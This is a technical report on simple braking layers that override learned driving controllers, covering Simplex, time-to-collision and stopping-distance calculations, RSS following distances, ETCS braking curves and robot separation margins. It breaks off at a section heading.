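# Time-to-collision and braking-distance layers beneath learned controllers

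## What a last-line braking layer is

A last-line braking layer is a simple safety system that sits between a learned controller and the brakes of a car or robot. It measures the distance to the nearest obstacle and how fast the gap is closing, and it brakes when little room remains to stop, whatever the learned controller has commanded. Because it works from distance and speed, it does not depend on recognising the obstacle. Such layers run on mobile robots and research vehicles, and automatic emergency braking (AEB) in ordinary cars works similarly.

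Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) down a street with a trailer standing in the lane. The learned controller misclassifies the trailer's flat side as something harmless and holds its speed. A second program reads only a lidar, a sensor that measures range with laser pulses. It does nothing at 60 metres, but at 30 metres, two seconds of travel from contact, it overrides the learned controller's command and applies the brakes without having identified the trailer. With half a second of delay and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs about 26 metres to stop, so it stops between three and four metres short of the trailer.

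*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) sets up much the same situation in CARLA, a driving simulator. A car controlled by a learned driver called TransFuser++ heads for a stationary obstacle in its lane. The researchers inject a fault that makes the learned driver miss the obstacle, so a separate lidar-based detector has to detect it and trigger the braking. This detector determines only whether an obstacle exists, not what kind it is.

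### Why engineers do not simply verify the learned controller

A learned controller is software that gets its behaviour from data instead of rules written by a programmer. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the versions that drive cars. The inputs may include camera images, lidar, radar, maps, the car's own speed and a route instruction. The output may be steering and throttle commands, or a path for a simpler program to follow. Some of these systems learn by imitating recorded driving, and others learn by reinforcement, which is trial and error against a numerical reward, usually in simulation.

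Verifying such a controller would mean proving that its output is acceptable for every input it could receive. One obstacle, which Bansal and colleagues point out, is that the computation needed to prove properties of neural networks does not scale to the large networks in modern driving software. They also call machine-learning components "inherently unverifiable", but this evidence does not show that, because the limit on network size is a practical one and may change as tools improve.

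The second obstacle would remain even with unlimited computing power, because a proof needs a statement of what to prove. Driving rules are written in terms of pedestrians, lanes and right of way, but the network takes in pixels and holds its intermediate results as long lists of numbers. Nobody has written down which arrays of pixels contain a child about to step off a kerb. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, tried to get round this with Alpamayo 1.5, a 10-billion-parameter NVIDIA driving model that produces a written explanation along with a path for the next 6.4 seconds. They treated the explanation as the specification and checked whether the path matched it. Of 150 explanations, 50 were unreliable, mostly because they cited things that the camera images did not support. Among the other 100, the path departed from the stated manoeuvre in 26 cases. Mismatched paths were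 unsafe more often than matching ones (27 per cent against 3 per cent), so the check has some value, but it gave frequent false alarms and missed some unsafe paths that matched their explanations.

Testing can also miss failures in a learned controller. Guan and colleagues describe how a controller trained by imitation drifts slightly from its teacher's behaviour, reaches situations that were rare in its training data, does worse there, and drifts further. A correct braking command can also be as bad as a wrong one if it arrives late. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that the usual software and hardware for running neural networks are designed for good average speed and deliver their outputs after highly variable delays.

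Engineers check where a learned controller's current command will take the vehicle, because this is a far smaller problem than checking the network's reasoning. *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, by Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, studies a one-tenth-scale racing car. One of the car's learned controllers has about 1.6 million trainable parameters, but the model of the car's motion has four variables: two for position, one for speed and one for heading.

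### One cycle of the layer

Time-to-collision (TTC) is the gap to an obstacle divided by the closing speed, which gives the time to contact if the closing speed stays constant. Stopping distance is the distance the vehicle travels during the response delay and while braking to rest. The braking envelope is the set of combinations of distance and speed from which the vehicle can still stop before contact, under stated assumptions about delay, grip and the obstacle's movement.

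The layer begins each cycle by measuring the distance to obstacles. Nesti and colleagues built one for a small wheeled rover whose lidar scans about ten times a second and returns many thousands of points per scan. Their program discards points higher than the rover and reduces the rest to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to either side. The layer doesn't use the rover's camera because distance estimates from images have larger errors and can be affected by lighting. Closing speed can be calculated from the change in distance between two scans, measured directly by radar, or, if the obstacle is standing still, taken from the vehicle's own speed.

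The layer then compares the distance or TTC with a limit, which in the simplest designs is a fixed distance or a minimum TTC. A better limit grows with speed, as stopping distance does. Musau and colleagues use a more elaborate test. Twenty times a second, their program computes every position the car could reach within the next second if it held its current command, deliberately overestimates that region, and checks whether it overlaps any walls or obstacles. They chose one second partly from measurements of how long the car took to stop from low speed. The computation is allowed 25 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond cycle.

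If the test finds no problem, the learned controller's command goes to the motors and brakes unchanged, as happens in most cycles in good conditions. Otherwise the layer substitutes its own command. In the design that Bansal and colleagues started from, the substitute is always a full stop. Their newer version first sends the violated limit back to the learned controller and requests a new plan, and it brakes only if that plan fails the same test. The end-to-end driver in their CARLA experiments cannot accept such a request, so they test replanning separately with a different planner.

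A braking layer needs a rule for when to return control to the learned controller. In the trailer example, the learned controller is still wrong after the stop, so a layer that released the brakes at once would receive the same bad command again. Musau and colleagues return control only after the learned controller's commands have passed the test for 25 cycles, or 1.25 seconds. This delay also prevents the two controllers from switching so fast that the car becomes unstable. On the rover, a human operator must acknowledge a safety stop before the neural network can drive again.

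### The Simplex architecture

This arrangement is an example of the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, developed for control systems. Simplex has an unverified controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a rule for switching between them. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation from Sha's group, credits the idea to Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" and describes it as a way to combine two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

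Sha first explains the idea with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow, verified one. The fast program may rearrange the list but cannot add, delete or alter items. The system then checks in one pass whether the result is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program overruns its time, the slow program sorts the list. The output is always correct without anyone having to prove anything about the fast program.

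A driving command is harder to check because there is no quick way to tell whether it is correct. Sha therefore tests only whether the simple controller could still recover after the command takes effect. The system rejects a command that might lead to instability and gives any other command the "benefit of doubt". His practical example is the Boeing 777, which has a second controller based on the older, well-understood control laws of the 747. The 777's sophisticated flight-control software should keep the aircraft within the range that this second controller can handle.

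In a braking layer, the simple controller is little more than the brakes, and the switching rule compares the gap with the distance needed to stop. The simple controller cannot drive the car to its destination, but it does not have to. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes this asymmetry central to Simplex, where the safe controller need not match the functions of the advanced one, and the advanced one controls the machine only while the monitor's conditions are met.

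The rule must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still succeed, which for a vehicle means inside the braking envelope. Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of seminar slides on Sha's paper, explains that nobody can prevent a car from hitting a wall by stopping it just before impact. Outside the braking envelope, steering may still help. If no available manoeuvre can prevent contact, the vehicle is in an unavoidable collision state, and the layer can only reduce the impact speed.

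Sha lists three conditions to verify before relying on the pattern's guarantee. Faults in the complex software must be unable to corrupt the simple part, the simple part must run on time, and it must work correctly under every fault the designers have assumed. Nesti and colleagues address the first condition with a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines, so that the neural network and the safety monitor can run on the same chip and share memory only through a controlled channel.

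For the racing car, Musau and colleagues had a sound method for computing reachable positions but did not verify their fallback, which steers towards open gaps. The car still collided in 93 of 1,440 simulated runs. Of those collisions, 53 came at the highest speed setting with controllers that had learned by imitation, and the researchers eliminated them in later runs by extending the look-ahead beyond one second. The physical car had no collisions in 80 runs, but that result needs some discounting because the track had no obstacles other than its walls. The track was also so narrow that the monitor kept intervening, leaving the learned controllers in charge for only about 9 to 26 per cent of the time, depending on the configuration. The researchers say that their architecture as a whole carries no proof and that the car can enter a state where a collision is unavoidable.

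Even a fully verified layer depends on conditions outside itself. The guarantee that Bansal and colleagues derive assumes that the sensors and brakes work and that obstacles stand still. It also holds for obstacles moving away from the car, since these only add room, but it does not cover a cyclist who crosses the car's path.

### Limits, triggers and scores

Time-to-collision began as a way to grade near misses, not as a way to control anything. Crashes at a single junction are too rare to count quickly, so from the late 1960s traffic engineers counted near misses instead. Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger*, proposed grading them by the time left until collision. According to *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, by Davis, Hourdos and Xiong, the Swedish version of the method at first classed a conflict as serious if a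 road user began evasive action less than 1.5 seconds before the expected collision. Its developers had to account for speed when they moved from urban to rural junctions.

The reason for that correction matters when a TTC of 1.5 seconds is used to trigger braking. With a stationary obstacle, 1.5 seconds corresponds to 15 metres at 10 metres per second and 45 metres at 30. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes about 8 metres from the lower speed and 75 from the higher. The same TTC therefore leaves ample room to stop at the lower speed, but at the higher speed the driver can avoid a crash only by steering.

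TTC is still commonly used for grading, where a developer replays a drive, or a batch of simulated ones, and reports how small the margin became. *DaVoS*, by He, Wang and colleagues, proposes a score that is also mainly for grading. It compares the distance to the first predicted conflict with the distance the vehicle will cover before any new decision can take effect, and converts the difference into a number between 0 and 100. They designed it partly because TTC often leaves out the system's own delay, and they state that it is "not an absolute safety certificate". Such a score can help to judge a braking layer, or raise an alert if it runs during the drive, but it cannot brake the vehicle by itself. Similarly, a log of comfortable TTC values is not evidence that a vehicle has a layer that would have braked if needed.

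A layer that enforces its limit all the time keeps the vehicle at a speed and following distance from which it can always stop, so it intervenes early, and often gently. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's published rules for safe distances, works on this principle. Such a layer interferes with ordinary driving and can also cause technical problems. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chattering, or rapid switching between commands, among the drawbacks of safety filters, which correct the controller's commands as they come. *Simplex* switching is an alternative to these filters.

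An emergency brake that triggers late, by contrast, stays inactive until a collision is close. This reduces false activations, meaning braking when there was no real threat, but the brake will sometimes act when the vehicle can no longer stop in time. AEB in production cars is of this type. This report counts both the constant limit and the late brake as braking layers, but evidence for one does not carry over to the other, because a proof that a vehicle never leaves its braking envelope applies only to a layer that acts before the envelope's edge.

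A braking layer can both limit a machine's speed and stop it. The rover that Nesti and colleagues built has two outer zones, where the layer caps its speed at 1.5 and then 1 metre per second, and an inner zone, where the layer stops it. They tested the caps by commanding the rover towards a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 metres per second. The caps had no effect in normal driving because the neural network never commanded more than 1 metre per second. When the researchers threw a cardboard box into the rover's path, the inner zone triggered a stop command within one 100-millisecond cycle.

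## Stopping distance and time-to-collision, worked through

A braking layer that compares the gap with the distance needed to stop must recalculate that distance in every cycle. The calculation uses three quantities: the vehicle's speed v, the response delay ρ (the Greek letter rho), and the deceleration a that the brakes then achieve. During the delay the vehicle holds its speed and covers vρ metres. It then takes v/a seconds to come to rest at an average speed of v/2, so braking takes up another v²/(2a) metres. The stopping distance is the sum:

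d = vρ + v²/(2a)

If the obstacle is stationary, the closing speed is the vehicle's own speed. Dividing d by v therefore gives the lowest TTC at which the layer can still trigger the brakes in time:

TTC = ρ + v/(2a)

The table applies both formulas to a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with a response delay of 0.5 s. The decelerations are round figures for illustration.

| Surface | Deceleration | Distance during delay | Distance while braking | Stopping distance | Latest TTC |
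|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 7 m/s² | 10 m | 28.6 m | 38.6 m | 1.9 s |
| Wet road | 4 m/s² | 10 m | 50 m | 60 m | 3.0 s |
| Ice | 1.5 m/s² | 10 m | 133 m | 143 m | 7.2 s |

The delay accounts for about a quarter of the stopping distance on the dry road but only 7 per cent on ice. Faster sensors and software therefore help a good deal on a dry road but very little on ice, where the car has to slow down beforehand. At 10 m/s on ice, the car needs 38 m to stop, about the same as at 20 m/s on a dry road.

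*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates difficult traffic situations in simulation and uses a version of the formula to separate physically unavoidable crashes from those that were the driving software's fault. This version assumes no delay and the hardest braking the vehicle can achieve. In the dry-road example, its limit for braking alone would be 28.6 m. A car with a half-second delay would need 38.6 m, so it could not stop for an obstacle between 28.6 and 38.6 m away, even though a car with an instant response could.

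### Why one TTC threshold does not suit every speed

The latest safe TTC rises with speed. In the dry-road example above, it is 0.9 s at 5 m/s, 1.2 s at 10 m/s and 2.6 s at 30 m/s. Analysts still often use fixed thresholds to count risky moments in recorded driving. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026), for example, repeats its count with thresholds from 1.0 to 4.0 s. An analyst can report all of those counts, but a braking layer needs a single rule for when to brake.

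Rearranging the TTC formula gives the highest speed at which a fixed threshold still leaves room to stop, v = 2a(TTC − ρ). With a delay of 0.5 s, the results are:

| Fixed TTC threshold | Dry road (7 m/s²) | Wet road (4 m/s²) | Ice (1.5 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 7 m/s | 4 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 2 s | 21 m/s | 12 m/s | 4.5 m/s |
| 3 s | 35 m/s | 20 m/s | 7.5 m/s |
| 4 s | 49 m/s | 28 m/s | 10.5 m/s |

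A threshold of 2 s works on a dry road up to 21 m/s. At 30 m/s it triggers the brakes 60 m from the obstacle, but the car needs 79 m to stop and hits the obstacle at about 16 m/s. A threshold of 4 s is long enough for any ordinary speed on a dry road. But at 10 m/s it would trigger the brakes 40 m from the obstacle, when the car could stop in 12 m. In town, the car would make emergency stops for queues and parked vehicles that any driver would handle easily.

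*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies the speed-dependent version to automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane on motorway-type roads. If a slower vehicle cuts in, the system must avoid a collision whenever the TTC at the moment of intrusion exceeds v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 s, where v is the closing speed. This is the formula above with a deceleration of 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.35 s. It gives 1.2 s at a closing speed of 10 m/s and 2.0 s at 20 m/s. The duty applies only if the other vehicle keeps its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s before the intrusion.

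A layer can also calculate how hard the vehicle must brake to avoid a collision, and act when the required deceleration approaches the most the brakes can deliver. Ignoring any delay before braking, the required deceleration is the square of the closing speed divided by twice the gap. For a TTC of 2 s, it is 2.5 m/s² at 10 m/s but 7.5 m/s² at 30 m/s, so it distinguishes situations that have the same TTC. The same regulation defines an imminent collision risk as a situation in which braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot prevent the collision.

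*Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts* prints the formula for required deceleration without the factor of two, which doubles every value. Its highest threshold, 5 m/s², therefore corresponds to a true deceleration of only 2.5 m/s². The error may matter little in a study that compares vehicles with one another, but a braking layer with the same error would intervene at twice the intended distance.

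*Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes another measure, time-to-brake, which is the time left until braking can no longer prevent the collision. For a stationary obstacle, it equals the current TTC minus (ρ + v/(2a)), if the calculation includes the delay. A layer can trigger when time-to-brake reaches zero, whatever the speed, but it still needs correct values for the delay and the deceleration.

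### Situations in which TTC misleads

The usual TTC assumes that both road users keep their current speeds, as in *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions*, a test protocol from the European car-rating programme Euro NCAP. The review *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) defines TTC more generally as the shortest time until the distance between two road users falls to zero under a chosen model of their motion, or infinity if their predicted paths never meet.

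A car can be following too closely even when its TTC is infinite. Suppose two cars travel at 30 m/s with a gap of 10 m. The gap is not shrinking, so the TTC is infinite. The leader then brakes hard, and the follower brakes equally hard 0.5 s later. Both cars need the same distance to brake, but the follower first covers 15 m at full speed, so it needs a gap of 15 m to avoid a collision and has only 10 m.

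If both brake at 7 m/s², they touch about 3.1 s after the leader starts to brake, at a closing speed of 3.5 m/s. If the follower has a layer that waits until the TTC falls to 1.5 s, the closing speed at contact rises to about 8.8 m/s. The TTC reaches 1.5 s 0.76 s after the leader starts to brake, and the follower's brakes take effect half a second later.

Some measures handle this case by calculating what would happen if both cars braked to a stop. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) describes one called the Potential Index for Collision with Urgent Deceleration. The leader brakes at once, the follower holds its speed for a reaction time and then brakes, and the index is the distance left between them once both have stopped. For the two cars above, it is minus 5 m. RSS bases its safe following distance on a similar comparison.

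Even this comparison can fail when the follower has the better brakes. Suppose the follower travels at 30 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², while the leader travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². With no delay, the follower stops in 56.25 m and the leader in 50 m, so the comparison gives a required gap of 6.25 m. But the follower is faster for the first 2.5 s and gains 12.5 m on the leader in that time, so if the gap is less than 12.5 m, the cars collide while both are still moving. Ruan and colleagues calculate the required gap both ways and use the larger one.

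The simplest remedy for the equal-speed case is to keep a minimum gap even when the TTC is infinite. *UN Regulation No. 157* requires a car under automated lane keeping to stay at least 1.6 s, or 26.7 m, behind the vehicle ahead at 60 km/h. From that distance, the system must avoid a collision even if the leader brakes as hard as it can. With equal brakes and a delay of 0.5 s, the follower would need only 8.3 m, so most of the gap allows for longer delays and leaders with better brakes.

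*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* notes that TTC is even less reliable at junctions. Two cars on crossing paths may be on course to miss each other by half a metre, which gives an infinite TTC, but light braking by one driver can cause a collision. This is less of a problem in car-following because small changes in speed alter the TTC gradually.

### What late braking still achieves

Suppose the layer detects the obstacle too late to stop. The car is travelling at 20 m/s, the obstacle is 25 m away, the delay is 0.5 s and the brakes deliver 7 m/s². The car uses 10 m before the brakes act, which leaves 15 m for braking. The impact speed follows from the same equations of motion:

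impact speed² = v² − 2a × (gap − vρ)

The square of the impact speed is 400 − 2 × 7 × 15 = 190, so the car hits at 13.8 m/s. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so the car still has 190/400, or about half, of its original energy.

Halving the delay from 0.5 s to 0.25 s makes a large difference here, lowering the impact speed to 11 m/s and the remaining energy to 30 per cent. On the wet road with the original delay, the car would hit the obstacle at 16.7 m/s with 70 per cent of its energy. On ice it would hit at 18.8 m/s, so braking would barely mitigate the impact.

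Each metre of braking removes the same amount of energy, but it removes much more speed towards the end. On the dry road, the first metre slows the car from 20 to 19.6 m/s, and the last metre slows it from 3.7 m/s to zero. A small error in braking distance can therefore cause a substantial impact. A car with one metre too little room to brake hits the obstacle at 3.7 m/s, and a car with five metres too little hits it at 8.4 m/s.

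Halving the impact energy does not necessarily halve the injury. At 13.8 m/s, or 50 km/h, a belted occupant is protected by a crumple zone and airbags, while a pedestrian has neither. Researchers estimate harm from impact speed using injury-risk curves, fitted to crash records separately for each kind of road user. These curves are not straight lines, so the same 6 m/s reduction may prevent many deaths in one speed range and few in another. A claim that a layer mitigates collisions should therefore include the impact speeds and who was hit, as well as the percentage of energy removed.

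### How certainty shrinks with the time horizon

The calculations so far treat the obstacle as stationary or give it a known motion. A real road user can turn, brake or speed up at any moment, and physics limits only how quickly. If their acceleration never exceeds a, then after t seconds they can be at most ½at² from where they would have been at constant velocity. This is because their velocity changes by no more than a × t, which adds up to at most ½at² of distance over that time.

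For another car, De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki, in *Safe Swerve Maneuvers for Autonomous Driving*, use limits of 4 m/s² sideways and 8 m/s² for hard braking. The bounds then grow as follows:

| Time ahead | Sideways, at 4 m/s² | Lengthwise, at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.5 m | 1 m |
| 1 s | 2 m | 4 m |
| 2 s | 8 m | 16 m |
| 4 s | 32 m | 64 m |

After half a second, the other car must still be close to its predicted position. After one second it could have partly left its lane, which is 3.7 m wide in De Iaco and colleagues' calculations. After two seconds it could be two lanes away on either side. These are limits on what is possible, and most drivers stay far inside them. The lengthwise ranges are also too wide at longer horizons, because a braking car stops rather than reversing. A pedestrian reaches top speed within a step or two, so a limit on speed gives a tighter bound, which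 grows in proportion to time.

Measurement errors add to the bound. Suppose a sensor may be wrong by 0.2 m in position and 0.5 m/s in speed. After t seconds these errors contribute 0.2 + 0.5t metres. At 0.5 s that is 0.45 m, almost as much as the 0.5 m from possible sideways movement. At 4 s it is 2.2 m, compared with 32 m from sideways movement. Better sensors therefore improve a half-second prediction much more than a four-second one, where most of the uncertainty comes from the other driver's choices.

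A layer has to look ahead for at least as long as the car takes to stop, which is ρ + v/a. From 5 m/s on a dry road this is 1.2 s, and another car can stray sideways by about 3 m in that time. From 20 m/s it is 3.4 s, and the other car can stray by about 23 m. A layer that braked for every position another vehicle could physically reach would work tolerably well in a warehouse or a car park, but on a main road it would brake for ordinary traffic in the next lane. De Iaco and colleagues make the same criticism of methods that treat other vehicles as adversaries. RSS avoids the problem by assuming that other drivers behave responsibly, which gives a usable following distance but makes the guarantee depend on that behaviour.

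### Braking or swerving

A car that can no longer stop before an obstacle may still be able to steer around it. Suppose it has to move 2 m sideways to clear the obstacle and can accelerate sideways at 4 m/s². By the ½at² rule, this takes one second at any forward speed, so the distance covered during the swerve grows in proportion to speed, while braking distance grows with its square. At 20 m/s, the car covers 20 m during the swerve and would need 28.6 m to brake to rest on a dry road. The two distances are equal at 14 m/s, and below that speed braking needs less room. If steering responds as quickly as the brakes, the delay adds the same 10 m to both distances at 20 m/s.

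De Iaco and colleagues did this calculation with a more realistic model, in which the car has to turn its wheels and its body rotates as it changes lane. At speeds above 8 m/s, swerving around a stationary obstacle took less distance than braking. When the car followed another vehicle at 20 m/s, swerving reduced the gap it had to keep by 65 to 79 per cent, depending on the speed of the vehicle ahead. At 15 m/s the reduction was 28 to 64 per cent.

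These figures overstate the advantage of swerving in an emergency because the researchers assumed comfortable braking at 2 m/s², less than a third of what a car can do on a dry road. They point out that harder braking raises the speed above which swerving needs less room than braking. But braking distance grows with the square of speed, so there is always such a speed, however hard the car brakes.

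Low grip also favours swerving over braking, at least in a simple calculation. Halving the grip doubles the braking distance but lengthens a swerve by only about 40 per cent, because the time needed to move sideways is inversely proportional to the square root of the acceleration. On ice, with 1.5 m/s² available for braking or steering, a car at 20 m/s would need 133 m to stop and 33 m to move 2 m sideways. This calculation ignores the skid that such a swerve may start. Tyres also share their grip between braking and steering, so a car already braking at the limit has little left for steering.

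A swerve also requires more information than braking does. The layer can brake using the distance and speed of whatever is ahead, but before swerving it must also establish that the space beside the car is empty and will remain so. After the one-second swerve above, the car is moving sideways at 4 m/s and needs another second and 2 m of width to straighten out. The whole manoeuvre takes 4 m of width, slightly more than a lane. De Iaco and colleagues assume that a free lane or shoulder exists.

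*UN Regulation No. 157* allows an evasive lane crossing only if the car has sensors to the front, side and rear that can assess the danger of entering the other lane. It is stricter about planned lane changes. Even if the rear sensors show an empty lane, the system must assume that a vehicle is approaching at the edge of their range, at 30 km/h above the speed limit or 160 km/h, whichever is lower.

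A mistaken swerve can put a car into the path of oncoming traffic, while a mistaken stop keeps it in its lane, with some risk of a collision from behind. This is a good reason for a simple layer to brake and leave steering to a system with more information about the road. However, the car will sometimes hit an obstacle that it could have avoided by swerving. In the late-braking example, the car has 0.75 s left after the delay. With 4 m/s² of sideways acceleration, it could move 1.1 m in that time, which is too little to avoid an obstacle directly ahead but enough to avoid one that only juts into the lane.

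### Errors in the inputs

The stopping formula is exact, but a vehicle has only estimates of its inputs. At 20 m/s on a dry road, an extra 0.1 s of delay adds 2 m to the stopping distance. Underestimating the speed by 1 m/s adds about 3.4 m, or 13.8 m on ice. A deceleration 10 per cent lower than expected adds about 3 m on the dry road and 15 m on ice. Overestimating the gap by 1 m reduces the margin by 1 m.

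Tyre grip causes the most trouble because a car generally finds out how much grip it has only when it brakes or corners hard. At 20 m/s, a layer that assumes a dry road starts braking 38.6 m from an obstacle. If the road is wet, the car needs 60 m to stop and hits the obstacle at about 13 m/s. If the layer always assumed ice, it would start braking 143 m away and be useless in traffic. Designers can estimate grip from temperature, rain and small amounts of wheel slip, or have the car drive more slowly when grip is uncertain.

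Gravity adds to a car's deceleration uphill and subtracts from it downhill. Going down a 5 per cent slope, a car loses about 0.5 m/s² of deceleration. This lengthens the stopping distance from 38.6 to 40.7 m on the dry road, from 60 to 67 m on the wet one and from 143 to 208 m on ice. On ice, a car going down a slope of about 15 per cent does not stop, because gravity cancels the braking.

Load has little effect on stopping distance as long as the brakes are strong enough to use all the available grip, because a heavier vehicle presses its tyres harder onto the road. Once the brakes are the limit, deceleration is inversely proportional to the vehicle's total mass. If a van's brakes can decelerate it at no more than 7 m/s² when empty, 30 per cent more mass reduces this to 5.4 m/s² and increases the distance it needs to stop from a speed of 20 m/s, which becomes 47 m.

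Brakes also take time to build up force. The response delay runs until the brakes reach the assumed deceleration, so the formula treats the car as holding its speed during the build-up. This overestimates the stopping distance, which is the safer error. If the deceleration rises evenly over 0.4 s, the car covers about the same distance as if it had held its speed for 0.2 s and then braked fully, so the overestimate is about 4 m at 20 m/s.

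The formula instead underestimates stopping distance if the learned controller is accelerating when the layer intervenes. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s² for the half second before the brakes act, it reaches 21 m/s and its stopping distance increases from 38.6 to 41.8 m. The driving score that He and colleagues propose includes this effect. They also list the sources of delay: waiting for the next sensor reading, computing, passing messages between programs, irregular scheduling and the response of the brakes or steering. Most of these vary from one cycle to the next, so the average delay is a poor guide to the delay in the worst cycles.

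To allow for this, He and colleagues add a margin to each input, such as the difference between the median delay and a high percentile. They warn that separate margins do not guarantee the same confidence in the result, because the errors may occur together. Heavy rain, for instance, can reduce grip and shorten a sensor's range at the same time. A designer who sets each input at its 99th percentile therefore cannot claim that the car will stop in time 99 times out of 100.

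### Safety margins on trains and around robots

The European Train Control System (ETCS) has a formal way to build such margins. It monitors a train's speed and position and applies the emergency brake if the driver is too late. Equipment along the track tells the train where it must stop, and the on-board computer calculates, several times a second, the last point at which emergency braking will still achieve this. ERA's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020), from the European railway agency, explains how engineers reduce, or derate, the braking performance that the computer may count on:

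guaranteed deceleration = nominal deceleration × K_dry × K_wet

K_dry allows for variation and failures among the brake components on dry rails. Engineers can calculate it by simulating many emergency stops with randomly varying parts, and the railway chooses the confidence level. Wet rails are much harder to model, so K_wet comes from field tests of the system that prevents the wheels from sliding. The railway may reduce the correction from K_wet where the rails offer better grip than in the tests. The computer then corrects the result for the slope of the track.

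ERA's example is a high-speed train travelling at 300 km/h on wet rails down a 1 per cent slope. The required confidence on dry rails is 99.9999999 per cent, which allows one emergency stop in a billion to fall short of the derated value. K_dry is roughly 0.8 and K_wet is 0.893, which together leave about 71 per cent of the nominal deceleration. If the nominal value were 1 m/s², the two factors and the slope would reduce it to about 0.62 m/s², and the braking distance would grow from about 3.5 to 5.6 km.

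The computer also allows for a speed error of 2.58 per cent and a brake build-up of 2.5 s, during which the train covers 208 m. The driver gets a first indication 13 s before the computer would intervene, which adds 1,083 m. The total in ERA's example is 7,513 m.

The calculated stopping distance is longer when less is known about a train's brakes. For a three-coach train at 160 km/h, ERA calculates 2,107 m using a detailed profile of the train's own brakes. The distance rises to 2,464 m using a single overall figure for braking power, which a general conversion formula turns into a deceleration. The extra 357 m only covers uncertainty about the train.

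ERA also warns against confusing the reliability of the brake command with the reliability of the brakes. The on-board equipment may fail to command the brakes at most once in a billion hours, but this figure does not describe how well the brakes work once commanded. Likewise, a car's software can be free of faults and still command a stop that the tyres cannot deliver.

Railways are still adjusting these margins because long braking distances reduce the number of trains that fit on a line. Marek and Bartholomeus (2024) led a workshop on changes that make the curves match real braking more closely. Some were already final in Baseline 4, the version of the ETCS specifications adopted in 2023, and others were still change requests. The method transfers only partly to cars. A train can get seven kilometres of warning because the signalling system supplies the stopping point in advance, while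 a car must detect obstacles with its own sensors.

Industrial robots that share a floor with people use a margin called the protective separation distance. The relevant standards are ISO 13855, on the positioning of safeguards, and ISO 10218-2:2025, on robot installations. The calculation resembles the stopping formula, but it also assumes that the person keeps moving towards the robot until the robot stops. It adds the distance the person can walk in that time, the distance the robot covers before and during braking, and allowances for the person's arm reaching past the sensor's edge and for errors in the measured positions.

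Suppose a robot arm moves at 1 m/s, starts to brake after 0.1 s and takes another 0.4 s to stop. A person walking at 1.6 m/s, the usual figure in ISO 13855, covers 0.8 m in that half second. The arm covers 0.1 m during the delay and 0.2 m while braking, for a total of 1.1 m. Allowing 0.85 m for the person's reach and 0.1 m for measurement error would raise the required separation to about 2 m. The calculation covers a person who walks straight at the robot, but not one who runs.

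Most of the 1.1 m comes from the person's movement, so the robot's stopping time matters more than the distance it travels while stopping. If the arm slows to 0.5 m/s as someone approaches, it can stop in half the time, and the distance before allowances falls from 1.1 m to about 0.6 m. A robot that slows down this way can keep working when a person is close enough that a robot at full speed would have to stop.

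## Proofs that braking in time prevents a collision

The stopping formula gives the distance a car needs to stop from one instant, but a safety proof has to cover the whole drive. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, the Mobileye researchers Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue that road testing is a poor substitute for such a proof. They want no more than one fatal accident in a billion hours of automated driving, a thousandth of the rate they give for human drivers. A billion-hour test at 30 miles per hour would cover 30 billion miles, and the developer would have to repeat it after any change to the planning software. Even a car with twice the permitted accident rate would have a 14 per cent chance of completing the test without a fatal accident.

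Their alternative is RSS, a set of driving rules simple enough to prove theorems about. The basic rule covers one car following another in a single lane.

### The RSS following distance

The follower must keep far enough back to stop safely if the leader suddenly brakes hard. RSS gives the minimum gap, from the follower's front bumper to the leader's rear bumper, as:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a_r ρ² + (v_r + a_r ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f)

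If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v_r | speed of the follower (the rear car) | 30 m/s |
| v_f | speed of the leader (the front car) | 30 m/s |
| ρ | the follower's response delay | 0.5 s |
| a_r | the most the follower may accelerate during the delay | 2 m/s² |
| b_r | the least the follower will brake after the delay | 4 or 8 m/s² |
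| b_f | the most the leader will brake | 8 m/s² |

The first three terms add up to the stopping distance of a follower that is accelerating when the leader brakes. The last term subtracts the distance the leader covers while braking to a stop.

With b_r at 4 m/s², the follower covers 15.25 m during the delay and 120.1 m while braking, and the leader covers 56.25 m, so the required gap is 79 m. With b_r at 8 m/s², the follower's braking distance falls to 60.1 m and the gap to 19 m. The gap shrinks because the designer is willing to count on harder braking from the follower, though the two cars may have identical brakes in both calculations.

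### How one safe stop protects the whole journey

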